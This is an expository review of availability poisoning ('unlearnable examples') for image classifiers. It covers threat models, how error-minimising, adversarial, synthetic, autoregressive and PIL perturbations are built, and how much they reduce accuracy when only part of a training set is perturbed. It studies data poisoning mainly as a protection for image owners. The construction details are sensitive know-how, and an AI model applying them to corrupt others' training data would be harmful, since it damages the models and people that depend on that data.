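# Availability poisoning with partly perturbed training data

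## What availability poisoning is and whom it is meant to stop

Availability poisoning means making small changes to training images so that a model trained on them performs badly on ordinary images. It began as a form of sabotage, but most recent work treats it as a way to protect people who publish pictures and do not want strangers to train models on them.

When a photographer puts her portfolio online, a company can download it with a scraper, a program that collects images in bulk, and train a model on her photographs and millions of others without asking her. She has some legal remedies. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective perturbations, cites the suits that artists and the picture agency Getty Images filed in 2023 against Stability AI, a maker of image generators. It also cites the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose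 models to publish summaries of their training content. But a lawsuit comes after the copying, and the photographer controls the file only until she uploads it, so any technical protection has to be in the image by then. The protection discussed here is the unlearnable example, a correctly labelled image with a small perturbation added so that a model trained on it learns little that carries over to clean images. Someone in the photographer's position is called the data owner, and someone in the company's position is called the data exploiter.

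Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that assign each image one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, the benchmark used in nearly every paper, consists of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes such as bird, ship and truck. A classifier has millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a program gives it labelled images and computes the loss, a number that is small when the model assigns the correct label a high probability. With the usual loss function, the loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The program then computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with a small change in each parameter, and moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. After many such steps, the developers measure test accuracy, the percentage of images kept out of training that the model labels correctly.

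In *Unlearnable Examples*, the paper that introduced the term, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on clean CIFAR-10 images and reached 94.95% accuracy. When every training image carried their perturbation, the same network reached 16.42%, where random guessing gives 10%. The effect is therefore large when the owner can perturb every image. The protection weakens when the exploiter also has some clean images, which is nearly always the case in practice.

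### Other kinds of poisoning

Data poisoning is any deliberate manipulation of training data, and most of it is not meant to protect photographs. In a backdoor attack, someone alters a small part of the training set so that the model misbehaves only when a test image contains a particular trigger pattern. Huang and colleagues rule out backdoors as a protection because the exploiter still gets a model that works as well as before on clean images. Attacks on single test samples are even narrower. The attacker chooses one photograph in advance and makes the model get it wrong while staying accurate on the rest.

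Indiscriminate poisoning, like availability poisoning, aims for low accuracy across the board, but it lets the attacker add new samples to the dataset or change existing ones without any limit. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, mention an early attack, from 2012, on support vector machines (a much simpler kind of classifier), in which one optimised sample could seriously disrupt training. The effect on deep networks is less clear. Huang and colleagues write that such samples lower a deep network's accuracy only slightly, whereas Zhe and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, write that the approach has an effect even when few samples are altered. Both papers agree that the altered images tend to look wrong, so a photographer can't use the method without spoiling her photographs.

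The table follows Zhe and Sakuma's comparison. The poisoned share is the percentage of the exploiter's training set that someone has altered.

| Kind of poisoning | Test images it should spoil | Typical poisoned share | Do the altered images still look normal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Any image containing the trigger | Under 10% | Usually |
| Single test sample | A few images chosen in advance | Under 10% | Usually |
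| Indiscriminate | Any image | Under 100% | No |
| Availability, full | Any image | 100% | Yes |
| Availability, partial | Any image | Up to 100% | Yes |

Availability poisoning is the hardest of these attacks to carry out, because the owner must make the model fail on images she has never seen, without a trigger, using changes that her own audience should not notice. Papers use these terms differently. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts backdoors as a type of "integrity attack", a term that Zhe and Sakuma use only for attacks on single test samples.

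### What each party can do and what each knows

Zhe and Sakuma write about partly perturbed data, and their threat model, which states what each side knows and can do, is the most useful one to start from.

The data owner may add perturbations, within a fixed size limit, to the images she publishes, but she may not change labels, add extra images or interfere with training. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) notes that she cannot amend the images after release, so an exploiter who knows about the perturbation can take his time choosing a countermeasure. Yu and colleagues define the exploiter's problem as finding a processing step, such as compression, to apply to every image before training so that the resulting model performs best on clean images. In the set-up of Liu and colleagues, he must do this with only the perturbed images, without seeing the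 clean versions or the perturbations.

The owner does not know the exploiter's network architecture, starting parameters or training settings, so she trains a surrogate model and computes the perturbations against that. She also does not know which clean images the exploiter holds. Zhe and Sakuma assume that she can collect other images from the same distribution as a substitute or, failing that, set aside part of her own collection. That seems reasonable for a large platform, which knows roughly what its pictures look like, but less so for a single photographer, whose portraits may have little in common with the other images the exploiter scraped.

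The calculation uses each image's label, so the owner has to guess which categories the exploiter will train on. Zhang and colleagues note that at least one method, Unlearnable Clusters, drops this requirement, but most of the experiments keep it.

The exploiter mixes the perturbed images with clean ones, treats them all alike, and trains a model from scratch (from random starting parameters) to minimize the total loss. All the images are assumed to be independent draws from the same distribution. Training from scratch is probably the least realistic assumption. According to *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026), most earlier studies tested only that case, although a realistic exploiter would start from a model already trained on other data.

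The owner succeeds to the extent that the final model has low accuracy on clean test images.

The original papers differ on who "the attacker" is. Zhe and Sakuma call the data owner the attacker and the exploiter the victim, as do Yu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues call the owner the "defender" and the scraper the "attacker". Huang and colleagues also call the owner the "defender", while Zhang and colleagues use "protector" for the owner and "adversary" for the exploiter. The meaning of "defence" varies too. Yu and colleagues use it for something the exploiter does to remove perturbations, while Liu and colleagues can use it for the perturbation itself.

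### The owner's optimisation problem

The owner wants perturbations that leave the exploiter with a bad model, but she can influence the model only through its training data. This makes for a problem on two levels, one inside the other. With full perturbation it reads

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{P}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x;\theta^*(\delta)),\,y\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

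Here $x_i$ is one of the owner's $N$ images, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $\delta_i$ is the perturbation she adds to it; $\delta$ without an index stands for all the perturbations together. $F(x;\theta)$ is the prediction of a model with parameters $\theta$ for image $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. In the second line, the exploiter trains on the perturbed images and gets the parameters $\theta^*(\delta)$ that fit them best. In the first line, the owner picks $\delta$ to make that trained model's loss on clean images as high as possible. $\mathcal{P}$ is the distribution of clean images, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The last condition caps the size of every perturbation at $\epsilon$.

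For partial perturbation the owner's goal and the size limit stay the same, and only the exploiter's training changes:

$$\theta^*(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}\big(F(\tilde{x}_j;\theta),\,\tilde{y}_j\big)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)\Big].$$

The new sum runs over $M$ clean images $\tilde{x}_j$ with labels $\tilde{y}_j$. The tilde marks these as the owner's stand-ins for the exploiter's real clean images, which she has never seen. If there are as many stand-ins as real clean images, the poisoned share is $N/(N+M)$. With $M=0$, the formula reduces to the one for full perturbation. The owner cannot change anything in the new sum, which pulls the parameters towards values that work on clean images, the outcome she wants to prevent.

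Both versions take far too much computation to solve directly, because the owner would in principle have to train a whole model again to see the effect of one small change to $\delta$. Every practical method therefore takes some shortcut, and Zhe and Sakuma's Parameter Matching Attack replaces the owner's goal with a different one.

### What 8/255 means for one pixel

A colour image stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. A perturbation size of 8/255 means that no number may change by more than 8, which is about 3% of the full scale. A red value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. At 25/255, the limit is nearly 10% of the scale, and the same red value can end up anywhere from 95 to 145. Each number gets its own change, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of them, so even the tighter limit leaves plenty of room for a hidden pattern.

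Huang and colleagues take 8/255 from earlier research as the limit below which people don't notice the change, and most later work has kept to it. Zhe and Sakuma also describe their perturbations as imperceptible, but they ran their main comparisons at 25/255, about three times that limit. A photographer might well notice changes of that size in a clear sky or a smooth background.

Accuracy results mean little without the size of the perturbations that produced them. Liu and colleagues tested CUDA, which applies the same random filter to every image in a class, and found that it changed CIFAR-10 pixel values by about 22/255 on average. With all training images perturbed, CUDA reduced test accuracy to 24.74%. When they clipped its changes to 8/255, accuracy rose to 87.45%, compared with 91.45% for clean training.

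### A platform and a minority of users

Training data can end up only partly perturbed even when a photo-sharing platform perturbs every upload. If an exploiter trains only on that platform's images, 100% of the training data is poisoned, which is the case most methods were built for. But the exploiter can add images from elsewhere. If he scrapes 800,000 perturbed images and finds 200,000 clean ones on other sites, or in an archive that someone downloaded before the platform began perturbing, the poisoned share is 80%.

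Training data can also be partly perturbed because a few people perturb their own uploads and others don't. Huang and colleagues had this case in mind when they wrote that perhaps only some web users would adopt the technique. The perturbed share is then tiny. A photographer with 2,000 pictures in a collection of a million accounts for 0.2% of it, and no one in this literature claims that perturbing so small a share can lower a model's overall accuracy.

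She may still get narrower protection, depending on what the labels are. Huang and colleagues trained a face-recognition model on clean photographs of 10,525 people and perturbed photographs of 50 others. On new, clean photographs, the model recognised the 50 with 16% accuracy and the others with 86%. The perturbation worked because each label was a person, so every training image with a protected person's label was perturbed. Someone who photographs dogs would get less protection, because thousands of other people's clean dog pictures carry the same label as hers. Protection was incomplete even for the 50, since the same network could still judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person. It had learned what faces look like from everyone else's photographs.

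### The clean-subset baseline and the two aims

If a model trained on a mix of clean and perturbed images scores lower than one trained on the full clean dataset, the perturbation is usually not responsible for the whole drop. Huang and colleagues perturbed 80% of CIFAR-10 and trained on everything, and accuracy fell from 94.95% to 86.85%. When they trained on the clean 20% alone, accuracy was 84.30%, so including the perturbed images had helped slightly. The drop of about eight points came from having 10,000 clean images instead of 50,000.

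The clean-subset baseline is the accuracy of a model trained on the clean images alone. It is the fair comparison because it is the accuracy the exploiter would have had if the owner had published nothing. If a model trained on both clean and perturbed images scores above the baseline, it has learned something useful from the perturbed images, and if it only matches the baseline, it has gained nothing from them. Only a score below the baseline shows that the perturbed images made the model worse, in which case the exploiter would do better to delete them if he can identify them.

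A baseline model that makes the same number of passes over only a clean fifth of the images takes a fifth of the training steps, which alone can lower its accuracy. Liu and colleagues avoid this by resampling the clean subset until it is as large as the full dataset.

Small gaps also deserve suspicion. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports accuracies slightly below those of clean training at poisoned shares of 10%, 20% and 30%. In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) report 85.38% accuracy for a mixed model at a share of 70%, about a point below their baseline of 86.44%. They say they trained a new clean-only model for each share, but their baselines at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% match those published by Huang and colleagues in 2021 to the second decimal, as do their figures for Huang's class-wise perturbation. They most likely reused the old numbers. If so, some of the mixed models and baselines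 come from different labs with different training set-ups, and a gap of one point could easily be an artefact.

Whether matching the baseline counts as success depends on the owner's goal, and researchers have not settled what that goal should be. Liu and colleagues divide earlier papers into two groups. The first wants the exploiter's model to behave as if it had learned nothing from the protected images, so that it does no better than random guessing when all the images are perturbed. The second wants test accuracy to be as low as possible. When all the images are perturbed, the two goals are hard to tell apart in practice, but they can still differ. A model that called every cat a dog and every dog a cat would get all of them wrong, even though it had learned to tell cats from dogs. Liu and colleagues favor the first goal for this reason. In their example, where 30% of the images are clean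 and 70% are protected, the model should perform as though it had trained on the clean 30% alone.

The disagreement matters much more with partial perturbation, because that same outcome is a complete success for an owner who wants her images to be useless and a complete failure for one who wants to damage the model. Zhe and Sakuma want to damage the model. Useless images are enough for a photographer who only objects to contributing, but they are a poor deterrent. A company that scrapes everything wastes some storage and computing time on her pictures, gets the model it would have had anyway, and has little reason to leave her out next time.

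## The first tests of mixing perturbed and clean images

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers published several methods for making perturbations, nearly all designed for an owner who perturbs every training image. Most of their papers also include a small side experiment in which the exploiter has some clean images, and these experiments are early evidence on partial perturbation. Knowing what the perturbations contain makes the results easier to understand.

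### Lowering the loss and raising it

Huang and colleagues called their perturbation error-minimising noise. An image changes a model's parameters during training only as far as its gradient allows, and an image whose loss is already close to zero has almost no gradient. They therefore looked for a small change to each image that would bring its loss close to zero. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the owner's surrogate model, the objective is

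$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

The program alternates between the two minimisations, which lower the same loss, one by changing the surrogate and the other by changing the perturbations. On CIFAR-10, it trains a ResNet-18 for ten steps on the images with their current perturbations, then adjusts every image's perturbation in 20 small steps. Each small step computes how the loss would change with every pixel value, moves each value by 0.8/255 in the direction that lowers the loss, and caps the total change at 8/255. The program repeats this cycle until the surrogate mislabels fewer than 1% of the perturbed images. The whole process takes about 60% as long as an ordinary training run.

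Sample-wise noise gives every image its own perturbation, while class-wise noise uses one perturbation for all images of a class. With the whole training set perturbed, sample-wise noise reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 19.93% and class-wise noise reduced it to 16.42%. Class-wise noise is easier to make but also easier to remove, since an exploiter can recover the shared pattern by averaging all the images of a class.

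Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, did the opposite and raised the loss. An adversarial example is an image with a small change that makes an already trained model mislabel it. Attackers normally use such images against a finished model, but Fowl and colleagues put them into the training set with their correct labels. They first trained a surrogate on clean images and then froze its parameters, written here as $\theta_s$. The untargeted version of their method makes the surrogate wrong in any way it can:

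$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta_s),\,y_i\big).$$

The targeted version moves each class towards one particular wrong class:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta_s),\,g(y_i)\big).$$

The function $g$ shuffles the labels so that no class keeps its own. On CIFAR-10, it moves every class three places down the list, so cat images are perturbed towards "frog" and frog images towards "truck". The attack takes 250 small steps per image, of the same kind as in Huang's method, and keeps each perturbation within the usual limit of 8/255.

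A ResNet-18 trained entirely on perturbed images reached 6.25% accuracy with the untargeted version and 7.25% with the targeted one, both below random guessing. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the targeted version reduced accuracy far more than the untargeted one. Accuracy was 66.56% with clean training, 36.63% with the untargeted version, and 1.45% with the targeted version.

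Huang and colleagues had also tried sample-wise error-maximising noise, with 20 steps per image, and concluded that it could not stop a network from learning. Fowl and colleagues later overturned that conclusion, getting 16.53% with 50 steps and 9.87% with 100. The number of steps clearly matters, but 50 steps already had a very strong effect, so some other difference in the set-up probably also played a part.

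Fowl and colleagues argue that the perturbed images carry real features of the wrong class. A cat picture moved towards "frog" contains faint frog features, invisible to people, under the label "cat". A model trained on many such pictures learns to associate frog features with the label "cat", and then classifies real frogs as cats. Two checks support this. The trained models confused the same pairs of classes that the surrogate had confused, and when Fowl and colleagues replaced the correct labels with the surrogate's wrong ones, accuracy on clean test images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. An exploiter can't relabel the images this way, because he would need the surrogate, and he would need the clean images to train it.

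### The shortcut explanation

Error-minimising noise lowers the loss and adversarial poisoning raises it, yet both ruin the model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, looked for something that the two kinds of perturbation have in common. They took the perturbations without the photographs, gave each one the label of its image, and trained a linear model on them. A linear model computes one weighted sum of the pixel values for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. This is too simple to classify photographs well, and a linear model trained on clean CIFAR-10 images labelled only 49.9% of them correctly. Trained on the perturbations, it labelled 100% of the error-minimising noise correctly, 100% of the targeted adversarial poisons and 91.5% of the untargeted ones.

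So the perturbations are shortcuts, easy patterns that predict the label. A network that trains on perturbed images can reduce its loss by learning the pattern, which leaves little pressure to learn what a bird looks like. Clean test images lack the pattern, so the network fails on them. Similarly, a model trained on ordinary photos can learn to recognise cows by the grass they stand on, then fail when the grass is missing. Huang and colleagues had already given this explanation for class-wise noise, but they thought that sample-wise noise had no explicit connection with the label. The linear model's perfect score suggests that sample-wise noise does have such a connection.

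Linear separability (the property that a linear model can tell the classes apart) might still be a side effect of the methods and not the reason they work. To check, Yu and colleagues made perturbations that had this property and no connection with any photograph or surrogate. For CIFAR-10 the procedure goes like this:

1. For every image, draw 25 random numbers from a normal distribution, and mix them with a random matrix that differs from class to class.
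2. Pick a corner of a 25-dimensional cube for each class, and shift the numbers of all its images to that corner. The classes now form separate clouds of points.
3. Turn each of the 25 numbers into a uniform patch of 8 by 8 pixels, lay the patches out as a five-by-five grid, and crop the grid to the size of the image.
4. Scale the pattern down to an average size of about 6/255 per pixel value, and add it to the image.

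The program took less than three seconds to process all of CIFAR-10, while each of the older methods took roughly an hour. A ResNet-18 trained on the result reached 13.54% accuracy.

Yu and colleagues' conclusion that linear separability is sufficient for a successful attack is slightly too strong, as their own control experiment shows. When they gave every pixel its own random value instead of using patches, the noise was still linearly separable, but test accuracy stayed high. Exploiters routinely crop and flip images at random during training, which destroys fine-grained noise. The shortcut must still be easy to learn after this processing.

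The shortcut explanation also doesn't account for scores below 10%. A model that learned only a meaningless pattern should guess at random on clean images, but the adversarial poisons produce systematic mistakes. Fowl's wrong-class features therefore seem to contribute as well. The two explanations are fairly compatible. In the targeted version, every cat carries frog features, which makes those features a reliable sign of the label "cat". In the untargeted version, the wrong classes are less consistent. Fowl and colleagues suspect that most ImageNet images moved towards a few classes, which would make the perturbation a poor guide to the label.

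### Autoregressive noise

If any easy pattern works, the owner can design one for the type of network she expects. Most image classifiers at the time were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image and compute a weighted sum of the pixels in each window. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) made noise that one such filter can identify perfectly.

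In an autoregressive process, each new value is a weighted sum of the values before it. Theirs uses the eight preceding values in a window of three by three pixels:

$$x_t=\beta_1x_{t-1}+\beta_2x_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_8x_{t-8}.$$

A smaller case with two weights shows why this is easy to detect. Let each value be 0.6 times the last one plus 0.4 times the one before that. Starting from 1 and 2, the sequence continues with 1.6 and 1.76. Starting from 5 and −1, it continues with 1.4. Although the two sequences look unrelated, a filter with the weights 0.4, 0.6 and −1 gives exactly zero on every three neighbouring values in both, because the last weight subtracts the value that the first two predict. On noise made with other weights, the same filter generally gives nonzero values.

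Each class gets three sets of weights, one per colour. For every image, the program fills the first two rows and columns with random numbers, then slides a window across the image, using the weights to compute the remaining values. It then removes the random border and scales the result. The random numbers differ each time, so no two images carry the same noise, but the noise within a class always follows the same rule. The weights come from a random search that rejects any candidate too similar to an earlier one. To show that the noise is easy to classify, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the parameters of a three-layer network by hand, and it classifies the noise without error.

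Instead of capping the change to each pixel value, as Huang and Fowl do, they fix the square root of the sum of all squared changes at 1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the typical change is about 4.6/255, although single values may change by more. A ResNet-18 trained only on perturbed images reached 11.75% test accuracy. The owner needs no surrogate model and no images besides her own, so this method suits a single photographer better than the others do, but she still has to know which classes the exploiter will use.

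### Random mixtures

Huang and colleagues repeated their 80% test with 20%, 40% and 60% of the training data poisoned, using both kinds of noise each time. In all eight comparisons, the model trained on both clean and perturbed images was 0.4 to 2.9 points more accurate than the model trained on the clean images alone. With 40% of the data poisoned by sample-wise noise, accuracy was 93.10%, less than two points below fully clean training. The noise was still effective without the clean images, since a model they trained on only the perturbed 80% failed on clean test images.

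Fowl and colleagues repeated the test with adversarial poisons. When a tenth of the data was clean, training on the clean images alone gave 82.30% accuracy, and training on the mixture gave 85.34%. With a fifth clean, the accuracies were 87.90% and 88.23%, and with half clean, they were 92.48% and 92.20%. The table compares some of these results with those of the two later papers. All figures are for CIFAR-10.

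| Perturbation | Tested by | Poisoned share | Clean subset alone | Mixture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | Huang and colleagues | 80% | 84.30% | 86.85% | +2.55 |
| Adversarial | Fowl and colleagues | 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | −0.28 |
| Adversarial | Fowl and colleagues | 80% | 87.90% | 88.23% | +0.33 |
| Adversarial | Fowl and colleagues | 90% | 82.30% | 85.34% | +3.04 |
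| Synthetic, linearly separable | Yu and colleagues | 50% | 92.4% | 92.9% | +0.5 |
| Synthetic, linearly separable | Yu and colleagues | 80% | 86.5% | 86.3% | −0.2 |
| Synthetic, linearly separable | Yu and colleagues | 90% | 82.6% | 85.7% | +3.1 |
| Autoregressive | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | 60% | 90.84% | 87.63% | −3.21 |
| Autoregressive | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | 80% | 87.90% | 83.28% | −4.62 |
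| Autoregressive | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | 90% | 81.01% | 76.13% | −4.88 |
| Autoregressive | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | 95% | 74.97% | 62.69% | −12.28 |

Fowl and colleagues write that adding poisoned data often lowers accuracy below what the clean data alone would give. Their results show this at lower poisoned shares, but the losses are small. On ImageNet, accuracy with the mixture was 1.6 points below that of the clean subset when 50% of the data was poisoned, and 2.6 points above it at 90%. They count a poison as effective if adding it brings no significant gain, and Yu and colleagues judge theirs in much the same way. By that standard, the gain at 90% counts slightly against the poison.

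The autoregressive results are the only ones in the table where the perturbed images consistently did harm. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also use a stricter test, calling a poison effective only if adding it makes the model worse than training on the clean images alone. Their most striking result comes from a training set in which only 5% of the images, 2,500 of them, are clean. Training on those alone gave about 75% accuracy. The text of the paper gives the drop from adding the other 95% as about 9 points, but the accuracies it reports differ by 12.3. The mixed result is an average of four training runs with an error of 5.6 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain either way. It is more believable that accuracy fell, because the mixtures also did worse than the clean images alone at every smaller share of perturbed images they tested.

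The effect was not unique to autoregressive noise, though. In the same experiment, with a fifth of the data clean, all six perturbations tested gave accuracies 2.9 to 4.9 points below that of the clean subset. Two of the six were error-minimising and error-maximising noise, for which the earlier papers had found small gains at the same clean share. (The labels and citations for these two disagree in the results, but both gave about 84.6% accuracy, so the discrepancy doesn't matter here.) Some difference in the set-up must have mattered, perhaps the limit on the perturbation or the training schedule. Autoregressive noise lowered accuracy much more than most of the others only when 5% of the data was clean, and even then a simple pattern of 16 coloured squares per class brought accuracy down to 67.24%.

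In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) ran the comparison with an exploiter who uses adversarial training, a defence that adds further perturbations during training. When 80% of the images carried their noise and the exploiter used the weaker of two defence settings, a model trained on the mixture scored 0.4 points lower than one trained on the clean subset alone. With each of three older methods, it scored about eight points higher.

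### How the baseline changes the verdict

In Fowl's test with a poisoned share of 90%, a model trained on 5,000 clean images and 45,000 perturbed ones scored 85.34%. The clean images alone would have given the exploiter 82.30%, so adding the perturbed ones gained him three points. The data's owner could claim that she had lowered the exploiter's score by nine points, because a model trained on the full clean dataset scored 94.56%, but the exploiter never had that dataset.

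The 45,000 perturbed images improved accuracy only slightly. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 clean images raised accuracy from 82.30% to 87.90%. If accuracy rises in a straight line between those two points, the 85.34% reached by adding the perturbed images to 5,000 clean ones corresponds to about 7,700 clean images. The perturbed images therefore helped about as much as 2,700 clean ones would have. The perturbations nearly succeed for an owner who wants her images to be useless, but fail completely for one who wants to damage the model.

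Part of the gain may come from the mixed model taking ten times as many training steps at this share. None of the four papers reports equalising the steps for CIFAR-10. With the autoregressive noise, the mixed model did worse than the model trained on 2,500 clean images, even though the mixed model took about 39,000 steps and the clean model about 2,000 (100 passes in batches of 128 images). The extra steps should have helped the exploiter, which makes the harm from this noise more credible.

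Using a baseline from another laboratory can reverse the sign of the perturbed images' apparent effect. Training on only 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, Huang and colleagues got 84.30% accuracy, Yu and colleagues 86.5%, and Fowl and colleagues 87.90%. This spread of 3.6 points is larger than most of the differences in the table. Huang's mixed model, at 86.85%, is two and a half points above Huang's baseline but a point below Fowl's. A reader who compared it with Fowl's baseline would conclude that error-minimising noise damages a model when 80% of the training images are perturbed.

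A milder version of this appears to have happened in a published paper. Yu and colleagues most likely copied their accuracies for the adversarial poisons from Fowl, since the figures at all four poisoned shares match Fowl's after rounding. At a share of 80%, the poisons seem to have raised the exploiter's accuracy by 1.7 points over Yu's own baseline of 86.5%, but the gain over Fowl's baseline is only 0.3 points.

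### Protecting whole classes

In all these mixtures, the perturbed images were chosen at random from every class. Perturbing whole classes has a very different effect. Yu and colleagues used error-minimising noise to perturb every training image in one, three or five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Accuracy on clean test images from the perturbed classes was 2.4%, 1.1% and 3.1%, respectively, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at about 94%. Their synthetic noise was equally effective.

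Adding noise to every image in five of the ten classes gave an average accuracy of about 48% across all ten. Spreading the same noise over a random half of the images gave 92.8%. Half the images were poisoned in both cases, so the poisoned share alone is a poor predictor of a model's accuracy.

The clean-subset baseline also changes. A model trained only on the five clean classes has no examples of the other five, so it gets all of those images wrong and can't score above 50%. The perturbed images therefore did little or no more harm than deleting them would have done. But an owner who controls a whole class is fully protected if the perturbed images are no more useful for training than deleted ones.

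Huang and colleagues saw the same thing when they protected only the birds. The model misclassified most clean test images of birds but rarely labelled other images as birds, and its accuracy on the other classes barely fell. In another test, they computed noise for the ships in CIFAR-10 and then added the perturbed ships to CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, to imitate a user whose pictures end up in a larger collection. By the end of training, the model could not recognise clean ships. Early in training it had recognised about 60% of them, which suggests that an exploiter who stopped early could have made some use of the pictures.

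Later methods reduced accuracy further on Huang's face-recognition test, where each class is one person. Accuracy on the protected faces was 16% with error-minimising noise, 8% with Fowl's targeted poisons and 13.6% with Yu's synthetic noise.

Several owners may have images in the same class, and they are unlikely to coordinate their noise. Huang and colleagues simulated this by making two sets of class-wise noise and giving each image one of the two at random. With every image perturbed, accuracy was 25.41%, compared with 16.42% for a single set. When the exploiter also used stronger augmentation (random changes to contrast, brightness and the like), accuracy rose to 56.20%.

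*Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) introduced a method that does not need the exploiter's labels. It runs the owner's images through a pretrained network and sorts them into ten clusters by their features. For each cluster, it trains a small generator network to produce one shared perturbation that moves the images' features towards the centre of a different cluster. The researchers tested this on Pets, a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, with a perturbation size of 16/255. Training on clean images gave 62.31% accuracy. Older methods, which had to rely on labels guessed by another model, reduced this only to 51–55%. The cluster method reduced it to 12.21%, and to 4.69% when it found the clusters with CLIP, a large model trained on pairs of pictures and text.

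For the mixing test, the researchers left some breeds clean, protected the rest, and compared a model trained on all the breeds with one trained on only the clean ones. The two models' accuracies stayed close as the number of clean breeds changed, so the protected breeds contributed almost nothing to training. They take this to mean that the technique protects only the people who adopt it.

That claim goes further than the experiment supports. Every breed in it was either fully protected or fully clean, as if all the owners of Persian cats had made the same decision. If only half of them protect their pictures, the results from random mixtures are a better guide.

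## Why a model still learns from the clean images

In most of the random mixtures, the model learned little from the perturbed images, and they did it little harm. If the shortcut explanation is right, this is because the clean images lack the hidden pattern, so the network can reduce its loss on them only by learning what birds and trucks look like. It has millions of parameters, enough to learn this as well as the shortcut.

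In January 2026, Liu and colleagues generalized this, claiming that unlearnable examples cannot lower accuracy much when only part of the dataset is perturbed. They support the claim with a test of eight methods, one of them new, and a short theorem. The theorem relies on an assumption about gradients that their own measurements only partly confirm.

### A linear surrogate

The new method, Perturbation-Induced Linearization (PIL), builds on the finding that a linear model can classify the perturbations of many older methods. If that is what makes them work, the owner hardly needs a deep network as her surrogate. PIL trains a linear model on the clean images and freezes it. It then adjusts the perturbation $\delta_i$ of each image $x_i$ in 30 small steps to lower

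$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}\big(\delta_iW,\,y_i\big)+(1-\lambda)\,D\big((x_i-\delta_i)W,\,u\big).$$

Here $W$ holds the weights of the linear model. The first term is small when the model can predict the correct label from the perturbation alone. In the second term, $D$ measures how far the model's prediction is from $u$, which gives every class the same probability, so this term is small when the model can't classify the altered image. The weighting $\lambda$ is 0.9.

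The owner subtracts the perturbation and publishes $x_i-\delta_i$. If the linear model classifies $\delta_i$ as "cat", subtracting it from a cat picture cancels the features that the model used to recognize the cat. The subtracted pattern then serves as the shortcut. The first term causes nearly all of the drop in accuracy. A ResNet-18 reached 13.12% accuracy with that term alone and 90.71% with the second term alone.

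Perturbing all of CIFAR-10 with PIL at 8/255 reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77%. Computing the perturbations took 41 seconds, compared with about 28 minutes for error-minimising noise and 11 hours for targeted adversarial poisons.

### Eight methods at shares from 10% to 90%

Liu and colleagues perturbed between 10% and 90% of CIFAR-10 with PIL and seven older methods. For every mixture, they also trained a ResNet-18 on the clean images alone. Two of the methods are new to this report: neural tangent generalization attacks, which use a mathematical approximation of very wide networks as the surrogate, and self-ensemble protection, which uses models saved at several stages of a single training run. The last two columns of the table are for mixtures with 90% of the images poisoned.

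| Perturbation | 50% poisoned | 80% | 90% | 100% | Clean subset alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 89.45% | 82.15% | 70.37% | 24.82% | 69.36% | +1.01 |
| Robust error-minimising | 89.03% | 79.80% | 74.86% | 23.24% | 70.05% | +4.81 |
| Targeted adversarial | 89.79% | 83.92% | 80.40% | 19.11% | 71.08% | +9.32 |
| Synthetic | 88.74% | 81.62% | 74.30% | 23.92% | 71.12% | +3.18 |
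| Neural tangent | 89.61% | 81.13% | 71.49% | 30.22% | 70.04% | +1.45 |
| Self-ensemble | 90.01% | 85.70% | 82.47% | 8.94% | 77.96% | +4.51 |
| Autoregressive | 90.62% | 84.96% | 79.55% | 17.57% | 77.96% | +1.59 |
| PIL | 89.73% | 83.10% | 74.81% | 12.87% | 68.78% | +6.03 |

When 80% of the training images were poisoned, accuracy was between 79.8% and 85.7%, whichever method the owner used. Most of the drop in accuracy, 41 to 74 points, came between 90% and 100%. With self-ensemble protection, accuracy was 82.47% when 5,000 images were left clean and 8.94% when none were. Cai and colleagues tested six methods, of which only error-minimising and synthetic noise are in this table, and report a similar range of 84.0% to 87.2% with 80% poisoned.

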